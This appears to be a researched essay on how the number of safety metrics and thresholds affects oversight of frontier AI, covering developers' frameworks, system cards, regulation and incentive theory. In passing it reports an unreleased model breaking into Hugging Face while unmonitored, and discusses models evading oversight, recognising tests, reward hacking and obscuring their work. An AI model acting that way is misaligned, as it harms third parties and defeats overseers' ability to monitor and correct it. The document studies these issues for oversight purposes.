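# When too many safety metrics weaken oversight of frontier AI

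## What safety metrics are for and how there can be too many

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models before and after release, because a model that can write software or plan laboratory work may also help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. These tests, called evaluations, examine what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A metric is any reported figure about a model, a safeguard or a developer, and one evaluation may produce several.

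The number of safety metrics has been growing, and most of them look sensible individually. But the people who oversee AI, in companies and in government, have limited time and fairly few decisions to make, mainly whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Nobody seems to have tested directly on frontier AI when another metric helps with those decisions and when it hinders them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on judgement, from public services and from hazardous industries, and only part of it applies to AI.

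### From a test to a decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could break into a hospital's systems. It can't very well try that, so it gives the model 50 computer-security exercises, each a small network with a deliberate flaw, and the model breaks into 39. That 78% success rate is a metric. It is also what people in public management call an indicator, a metric that stands in for something they cannot observe directly.

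Before the test, the company chose 70% as its threshold for a closer look by experts. A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a stated action is due. A target, by contrast, is a value that an organisation is told to reach. If a regulator ordered the company to block 99% of requests for help with an attack, that target would give the staff a reason to raise the number itself.

Companies publish policies, called safety frameworks, on which risks they test for and what they do at each threshold. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, and nine of them had defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

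OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows most clearly how test results lead to a decision. Automated evaluations come first, with "indicative thresholds" like the invented 70%. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability or a study by an outside laboratory. OpenAI defines the capability thresholds in words. For cybersecurity, one way to reach the level called High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the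 board oversees the decision.

In the invented case, the group asks for a deep dive. The experts find that solutions to ten of the exercises the model solved were online before its training ended, so it may have memorised them. Without those ten, the score is 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, just above the 70% threshold. But the model might have scored higher with a better set-up, and OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to measure a model's full ability as a lower bound. The group has to weigh these two points against each other, and it can't use the threshold to do that. Suppose it recommends release with a filter on requests for attacks, and the leadership agrees. The company then publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a model and sets out its evaluations and safeguards.

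System cards condense many tests into a few judgements of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but also, "with some uncertainty", that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues from the evidence to an overall level of risk. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these appear every three to six months, whereas a system card comes with each new model. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

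Some readers of these metrics are outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. Legislators have an interest too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to policies that companies first wrote for themselves.

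People disagree about how much a numerical threshold should decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, argues for numerical thresholds that developers publish in advance, so that a given result leads to a predictable response with little room for discretion. Microsoft prefers thresholds in words, arguing that the science is young and models differ. Experience so far gives Microsoft's position some support. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model had not crossed one of the company's thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A fixed number can still be useful in such a case as a trigger for a review, but it is much harder to find a number that could replace the review.

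OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the one above High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. After more tests, it concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. For the first three weeks, then, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the Critical level, before it had concluded that Astra met it.

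### One figure, several purposes

The possible readers of the 78% in the invented case want different things from it. *Why Measure Performance?* (Behn, 2003) lists eight purposes the head of a public agency might have for measuring performance: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. Behn treats improvement as the real aim and the other seven as means to it. His central argument is that each purpose needs measures with different characteristics, so no single measure can serve all eight.

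For Behn, learning means finding out why something works or fails, which requires many varied measures, broken down finely enough to reveal anything unexpected. An engineer at the invented company would have little use for the 78% figure alone and would want the record of each exercise, especially the eleven failures and any unexpected successes.

Control means checking whether people did what the rules require, and for that Behn recommends measuring inputs that a superior can regulate. In a safety test, for example, a superior could check whether the testers gave the model its full set of tools and finished before the release date, but the model's score would hardly matter for this purpose.

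Public accountability, in its strict sense, means that a named person or body must explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Behn leaves accountability off his list of purposes and treats it as something managers may promote by evaluating, controlling or motivating, depending on what people mean by the word. Of these, a published safety figure probably comes closest to evaluation, which always needs a comparison with last year, a similar organisation or a professional standard. Behn illustrates this with a truck that has gone "6.0 million", which is impressive only if the unit is miles rather than inches. Similarly, a reader who sees 78% in a system card has little basis for judging it without knowing what the previous model scored or what a skilled human would score.

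Organizations are also tempted to publish whatever reassures the public. Behn gives the example of a state motor-vehicle department, whose mission is road safety but whose visitors mostly care how long they stand in line. If the department wants public support, it should advertise shorter lines. That is reasonable advice for promotion, but shorter lines don't help anyone find out whether the roads are safe.

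These purposes can conflict even when they rely on the same figure. Behn observes that organisations tend to punish failure, so people hide unusual data that others could use to assign blame, even though the organisation could learn from exactly those data. An AI company that delays launches because of a test score gives its staff a similar motive to test less thoroughly. Behn argues from cases and the management literature and offers no experiment. The article concerns managers of public agencies, who are usually trying to raise their own performance, whereas a safety team is often trying to find out whether it should stop something. The point about matching measures to purposes applies to both, though the list of eight purposes might look different for AI.

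### When one more metric is one too many

There are too many metrics when adding another makes decisions worse or makes it less clear who must act. This can happen even if the added metric is accurate. The limit depends on who uses the metrics and how much time they have. Forty may be fine for a team of engineers with a month to review them, but far too many for a board with an afternoon.

Suppose the invented company adds another 200 security exercises, also with a threshold of 70%, and the model scores 66% on them. The Safety Advisory Group now has one score above the threshold and one below. The second score is useful if the new exercises test a different skill, but if they mostly test the same one, the group has learned little and anyone who wants to release the model has a lower score to cite. If a contractor runs the new exercises while the company's security team runs the old ones,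 and no rule says which result takes precedence, each may leave it to the other to raise the alarm.

One problem with having many safety metrics is that they can be expensive to produce. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) that a model handles, adds about 20% to the computing power required. This spending makes decisions worse only when the money or staff time would otherwise have gone to a better test.

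A developer can lengthen a report with little effort, but every regulator and outside researcher who reads it must spend more time on it. Behn (2007), in *Only a Very Few Priority Measures*, calculates that a two-hour meeting with twenty measures on the agenda leaves six minutes for each. He adds that a manager under review can exploit this by starting with the measures that improved, which leaves less than six minutes for each of the rest. Readers of system cards also have to choose what to focus on. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has reviewed many of these cards, begins *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by explaining that after so many of them, the review will focus on what is new. That is sensible, but it could lead readers to overlook a problem that appears in every card.

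Each metric needs someone who has to respond when it changes, and each new one creates another chance that two people will each think the other is responsible. A long list also makes poor results easier to excuse. Behn points out that with enough measures, some will improve by chance in any period, and a manager can take credit for those and blame the economy or the budget for the others.

Lists of measures grow despite the burden they create. Behn argues that once people pay attention to the measures, every unit wants its own on the list to show that its work matters. Outside groups want theirs included too, and researchers want figures they can compare across agencies. Every proposal comes with a good reason, and nobody asks to remove a measure.

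### Collecting a figure and acting on it

Behn recommends putting a very few "priority measures" at the top of every chart and the start of every meeting, and keeping a separate long list of other measures, which may keep growing. Oversight of AI needs a slightly sharper distinction, between all the metrics a company collects and the smaller number that can trigger a decision. A priority measure gets attention, but a metric that triggers a decision also has a threshold, an action that follows, and a person who must take it.

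In 2025 OpenAI made a similar change to its framework, which had graded capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The new version dropped "low" and "medium" because, according to its change log, those levels had no operational role. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two remaining levels as thresholds "that map to specific operational commitments". Two thresholds in each of three risk categories make six capability thresholds, however many evaluations OpenAI runs to judge them.

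The length of a system card is a poor guide to whether its developer has too many metrics. Engineers may use a hundred metrics to find faults without harming a decision that rests on six. Problems arise when the people making the decision receive all hundred with no indication of which ones matter, or when several metrics have thresholds that call for conflicting actions.

### The danger of measuring too little

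Any argument for fewer metrics has to address the risk that a danger will go unseen because nobody was measuring it. Behn also takes this risk seriously, arguing in the 2003 article that a credible evaluation needs several measures and several standards of comparison. A note from the following year is titled *On Why Public Managers Have to Have Multiple Performance Measures* (Behn, 2004).

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports. This is a problem for anyone who wants to save effort by measuring only where the risk looks high, because OpenAI's estimate of the risk was wrong. A gap in monitoring can also allow harm that a company cannot undo, such as an intrusion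 into someone else's computers, whereas a public agency that neglects a measure for a month can usually resume it the next month.

The case gives strong reason to collect more data, but much less reason to show decision-makers more figures. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models, and aims for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring processes an enormous amount of data, almost none of which a human will ever read. Its value depends on whether the rare alert reaches someone who can stop the training run.

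## How many metrics developers and regulators now use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a total of 17 safety thresholds if each capability level that their frameworks tie to a response is counted as one. Each broad kind of danger that those levels cover counts as one risk area.

| Company | Version of the framework | Risk areas | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 | 4 |
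| OpenAI | 2 (2025) | 3 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | 4 | 7 |

The evaluations that inform these thresholds far outnumber them, and reports on the evaluations can run to hundreds of pages. Yet some of the closest readers of the frameworks complain that companies commit to measuring too little.

### Seventeen thresholds, mostly in words

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, and the company applied both to Claude Mythos 5.1. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and could plausibly commit sabotage serious enough to make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers AI that can automate the work of large teams of top researchers. Cybersecurity has no row in the table of thresholds, although *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a newer model, describes safeguards against its use in cyberattacks.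 A company can evidently measure a danger and guard against it without setting a threshold for it, so the count of four understates the number of dangers Anthropic acts on.

OpenAI's six thresholds are the High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Two concern automating AI research, and the others concern cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In April 2026 Google added two "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers smaller CBRN attacks. A model reaches the other when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google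 can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" for its critical levels. These draw on test results and expert opinion, and warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Counting one alert threshold per critical level would raise Google's total from seven to twelve. Alert thresholds are also easier to move. If a model reaches one, but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, they may update the threshold. That is reasonable when a test has become too easy to indicate much about the danger. But an outsider who saw only that the threshold had moved could not tell whether staff moved it because the test was too easy or because the result was inconvenient.

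Nearly all of the 17 thresholds are qualitative. The main exception is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

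In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate therefore produces a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, which is easy to mistake for 18-fold.

Despite these numbers, Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Claude Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided that it had not. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes a doubling, but Anthropic's policy distinguishes researchers' productivity from the rate of progress, and doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

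### Hundreds of pages of results

Evaluations are harder to count because one test may take up a chapter or a single line, and may yield one figure or twenty. Counting each numbered section about a test as one evaluation gives only a minimum.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 18 such sections by page 92, where it begins to cover whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. The number of pages on each risk doesn't match its number of thresholds. Cybersecurity has one critical level and takes up seven pages. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have one critical and one tracked level and take up twelve. Harmful manipulation takes up fifteen, although Google calls its critical level for manipulation exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". A new area may need more explanation, but readers who judge a risk's importance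 by page count would probably misjudge Google's priorities.

Anthropic's system cards can be longer still. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the June 2026 card at 319 pages, which would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. The card for version 5.1 followed in September and had more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Between the two, Anthropic also released a risk report and a card for Claude Opus 5.

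Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Anthropic has one threshold for misaligned AI, but the alignment chapter in this version's card, which examines whether a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intended, must have at least 25 subsections. Mowshowitz's review of the card refers to sections of that chapter numbered as high as 6.4.9, 6.5.7 and 6.6.4.9, which implies at least nine, seven and nine subsections in three of its parts. Some may be introductions, but others probably describe several tests.

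OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page, so its length can't be measured in pages. A shorter companion, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, has at least seven numbered findings. One of these covers difficult requests from real users, attacks by human testers, unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and the model's treatment of users under 18. As with the other two companies, a reader who wants to know what OpenAI decided has to pick out a few judgements, such as that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, from many results that triggered no action.

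The published results cover only part of the testing. Google examines several versions of a model during development, and may run lighter forms of the main tests to confirm that a new version is still below the thresholds. Google staff may therefore see several results for an evaluation that appears once in the public report.

Behn argued that a figure means little without a comparison, but more figures do not always make models easier to compare. The product page for Claude Fable 5.2 has a table of results on 14 benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, for up to five models. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. According to a note below the table, each company's scores come from different tasks. A reader therefore can't use the table to tell which company's model would be more helpful to an attacker, even though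 it seems to compare them.

Companies also revise these reports after publication. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected a description of one chart's results and the name of the model on charts in three sections. OpenAI made a more important change to the Astra card after six days. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how training related to one of them, a "honeypot" that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. Earlier readers had to judge the results without this explanation, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

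### Who receives the reports

Governments now require some of this information. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover risks from models they use internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear.

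*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California still has to settle basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through the incident reports.

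In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example on METR's website that appears to follow the Code, provides for outside assessments of models, incident reports with deadlines that depend on severity, and a review of the framework at least once a year. The companies' own frameworks cover three or four areas of risk, but this one lists many more to consider, including economic security, freedom of expression and the welfare of non-humans.

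Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy. This helps keep the policy focused on a few central measures, but a new law may add another document and another office that must decide whether to respond.

For a regulator, checking all this is probably harder than reading it. If each of the twelve companies with a framework published a 200-page report every quarter, one person reading at two minutes a page could finish the year's 9,600 pages in 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Checking the claims would take far longer, because an official would need access to the models, the skill to rerun tests, and enough experience to notice that an important test was missing.

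People with those skills may be scarce. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that regulators and the companies they oversee recruit from the same group, though three cases are too few to establish a shortage.

Outside organisations also grade the companies, which adds to the number of metrics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written mostly by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six domains. It gave three companies failing grades: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

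Grades like these can encourage companies to run more tests. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six domains, but OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it had "a broader evaluation suite". Breadth deserves some credit because a narrow set of tests can miss a danger, but a company that wants a better grade has a reason to add evaluations even if none of them would change a decision.

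### The case that companies measure too little

SaferAI's study makes the opposite complaint in the most detail: that developers' safety frameworks leave out too much. The researchers drew their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored each framework on how fully it met them. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%.

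The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the missing commitments are therefore ones that at least one company has already made.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
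| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements such as internal audit from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and more tests for dangers already on their lists would not raise that score.

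All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept. The researchers want each company to state this limit and then translate it into pairs of measurable conditions, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. The invented company with the 50 security exercises could commit in advance that if a model solves more than 70% of them, the filter must block at least 99% of requests for help with an attack. If the filter falls short, the company pauses development or release until it has better controls. It would also have to explain why 99% is enough to keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

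The median of 18% is a rough measure. The researchers scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. Their standard also comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the study's authors. Someone who doubts that AI companies should copy the nuclear power industry would give the scores less weight.

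METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the same year, covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, which the companies have since replaced. Anthropic's new policy might gain points for its risk reports and plans for outside review. It might lose some because Anthropic now says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead calls for a strong argument that the model is safe, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument good enough.

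Google's current framework is still open to much of the study's criticism. The company will release a model that has reached a critical level once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but the framework does not identify that body or put a number on acceptable risk. Google may also consider whether other companies' models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add less danger. This makes sense for a single release, but the SaferAI researchers point out that if every company reasons this way, standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to add much risk.

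Developers can have honest reasons for leaving out numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as highly uncertain because there is little historical data. If a company set a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, neither the company nor a regulator could currently tell whether a model was within it. The argument is weaker for safeguards, because a company can measure how often a filter blocks a fixed set of attacks and state the required rate beforehand, even if it can't calculate how many lives the filter will save.

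Outside checks exist, but companies keep much of the control over them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on independent testing for each of its three areas of misuse, but in its framework Google says only that it may involve outsiders "where appropriate". Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports once its models reach the threshold for automated research. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and longer company reports would not meet either need.

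### A surplus of results and a shortage of commitments

Companies can report too many results about their models and still commit to doing too little in response. Setting one pair of conditions for each of the 17 thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards, would take only 34 figures. Some thresholds would need several pairs, since no single test covers everything that a weapons programme or a sabotage attempt requires. But even five pairs for each threshold would make only 170 figures, which could fit in a few pages.

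The biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrate both complaints. In one exercise, experts had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

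The estimate of time saved rose by nearly 80%, but the feasibility scores suggest that the plans were still poor. The participants' statements are opinions about what they could have done without help, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with an unaided group. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would require stronger safeguards, readers could see how far the model was from that score and, if a later model reached it, whether the company kept its word.

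California's fines may discourage companies from making specific safety promises. The state can more easily prove a violation if a company's framework says "6 out of 10" than if it promises "appropriate" safeguards. Unless regulators also require a minimum level of detail, the law could penalise the companies that make the clearest commitments.

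## Theory: when one more metric helps and when it harms

The strongest theoretical argument for collecting more metrics comes from economics. Holmstrom (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that any signal with new information about a worker's conduct, however noisy, can improve the worker's contract. An overseer who followed this result, now called the informativeness principle, would reject a metric only if it added no information to the others. But the proof assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and that the worker exerts only one kind of effort. Without those assumptions, even an accurate metric can make oversight worse.

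### Why an extra signal has value

In Holmstrom's model, an employer can't see a worker's effort, only a result that depends partly on luck. If pay depends on the result, the worker has a reason to try but can lose pay through bad luck, and so will want higher pay in return. Another signal is useful if it helps the employer separate effort from luck.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Sometimes the machine breaks down because of a component he doesn't control. An employer who can find out which component failed can pay him more in those cases, and so get the same level of care for less money.

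The exact condition involves the result x, the extra signal y and the worker's action a. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The action appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain y, so an employer who already knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. In every other case, y has value. Holmström (2016) gives the example of burglary insurance in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. A break-in is evidence about the precautions a homeowner took, but the size of the loss may not be. If it isn't, the insurer should charge the homeowner a fixed sum after any break-in and cover the rest. If the invented company turned its 39 successes out of 50 into a letter grade, its safety group would have a second metric but no new information.

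Noise doesn't matter because the employer can give the signal a very small weight. A noisy signal adds luck to the worker's pay, but as the weight shrinks, this added risk shrinks faster than the improvement in incentives.

Holmstrom says that the result holds for a signal "costlessly obtained and administered into the contract". The employer must also be free to adjust pay to the signal in any way. If the contract limits how pay can vary, for example by allowing it to change only at a fixed step, an informative signal may be useless. A safety threshold is such a step. If the invented company's experts take a closer look at any model that scores above 70%, evidence that lowers their best estimate from 78% to 75% does not change what happens next.

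### How a metric moves effort between tasks

A worker with several tasks can respond to a metric by neglecting the tasks it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a teacher who has to teach basic skills and encourage curiosity. Standardised tests measure the basic skills, but nothing measures curiosity. If pay rises with test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on curiosity and more on preparing students for tests.

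In the simplest version of the model, the teacher cares only about the total time worked and spends it wherever it pays best. An hour on each task must bring the same reward, or the teacher will drop the task that pays less. Since the school can't reward teaching curiosity, it can protect that teaching only by not rewarding test scores either. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a home contractor. If unmeasured qualities such as attention to detail are essential, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for finishing on time, even though the homeowner can easily see whether the work is late. They assume people will do some work without an extra reward, since otherwise a contractor on a fixed fee would do nothing.

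A new metric can therefore protect a neglected task, take effort from an unmeasured one, or do both at once. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the multitask model to AI systems in a way that makes an example easy to work through. Suppose a safety team has 45 hours a week for three equally valuable tasks: running security exercises, checking the filter, and looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. Half of the team's motivation comes from metrics and half from the real value of the work. Each task has diminishing returns, because its value grows as the square root of the hours spent on it.

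If the company has a metric only for the security exercises, the team spends 30 hours on them and 7.5 each on the filter and the search for unknown dangers. When the company adds a metric for the filter, the team spends 20 hours on the exercises, 20 on the filter and 5 on the search. The filter gains 12.5 hours, 10 from the exercises and 2.5 from the search. The total value of the work rises by about 2%.

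But if the search is three times as valuable as each of the other tasks, the same new metric takes about five hours a week away from the search, and the total value falls by nearly 2%. Wang and Huang sensibly recommend expanding evaluation where the risk is high, but their model doesn't show that every extra metric will help.

The argument for more metrics is stronger when the agent optimises only those metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that optimises only some of the qualities its owner values. They prove that if it settles on a final state, every quality it ignores ends at its lowest possible level. In their example, an online content recommender must balance advertising revenue, engagement, diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100.

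An even balance gives each of the four qualities a score of 5, for a total of 20. If no score can fall below zero, a system that optimises only one quality ends with a total of 10. Optimising two gives about 14, three about 17, and all four 20. Each added metric helps here because the qualities the system isn't optimising already score zero and can't fall further. A safety team that still does unmeasured work out of professional duty has more to lose, because a new metric could draw effort away from that work.

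AI systems that use many tools are hard to test completely, because testers have to check the tools in combination as well as separately. By Wang and Huang's reasoning, if every pair of tools interacts, a system with 10 tools has 10 + 45 = 55 things to test, and one with 20 has 20 + 190 = 210. A company that writes five tests per tool would cover 50 of the 55 in the smaller system (91%) but only 100 of the 210 in the larger one (48%). This gap may matter less than it appears to, because work on a measured quality can also improve a related, unmeasured one.

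The multitask model also offers remedies that don't require another metric. An employer can weaken the reward for easy-to-measure tasks, or give those tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have one team run the scored exercises and another team, with no numerical target, look for unknown dangers.

All of this depends on what people want. Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, argue that systems of targets and incentives tend to backfire when their designers wrongly assume that employees are self-serving. The models also apply to metrics that carry a reward or a penalty. If the company only records a figure, people have no reason to change how they spend their time unless they suspect it will become a target.

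### Goodhart's law, and why several metrics are harder to game

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. His remark was about monetary policy, but it spread to many other fields as Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and recommends combining several metrics with qualitative accounts.

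The multitask model explains one way this happens, and cheating is another. Holmström describes how the American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily and set ever tighter sales goals, until some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank paid $185 million in penalties. The accounts had no real activity, so a second metric, such as the amount of money passing through new accounts, would have made the fraud harder because managers would have had to fake the activity too.

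Goodhart's law can also operate without dishonesty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a metric as the true goal plus an error. A company that tries many versions of a safeguard and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick one whose score was raised by a lucky error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this does little damage and the top scorers are still good. But if very large errors are common enough, they dominate the top scores, and among those, higher scores go with lower real quality.

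Combining several metrics can reduce this problem. If four metrics have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them usually halves the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining metrics may be key to weakening Goodhart's law, but leaves open how to combine them. Averaging is least reliable where Goodhart's law is most severe, because a single enormous error can still dominate the average.

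Several checks also make cheating riskier. If each independent check has a chance s of catching a cheat, the chance of escaping K of them is (1 − s)^K. With s = 30%, a cheat escapes one check 70% of the time but all five of five checks only 17% of the time. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for AI agents. In its simulation, a scheme that allocated resources according to verified performance cut the rate of gaming from 33% to about 12%. The scheme changed much more than the number of checks, so extra checks can't account for the whole reduction.

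The formula no longer holds if the checks all fail for the same reason. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well on all five checks. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that above some level of capability an AI system would gain by making its work harder to evaluate. Developers might then add tests and still end up with weaker oversight.

### False alarms and missed dangers

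Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly flag a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one will flag it about 23% of the time. For K independent checks with a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives this chance as roughly 40% for ten tests at a 5% rate, and *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives it as over 64% for twenty.

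Suppose the invented company runs 50 independent tests, each checking a different way its new model could be more dangerous than the last one, and each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the model is no more dangerous in any of these ways, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. On average, the company will get 2.5 false alarms each time it runs the tests. If the tests share data or methods, the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

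The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate near 5%, the company would run each test at 0.1%. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict and would allow 0.103%. However, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that Šidák is valid when the tests are independent, whereas Bonferroni works for any kind of dependence.

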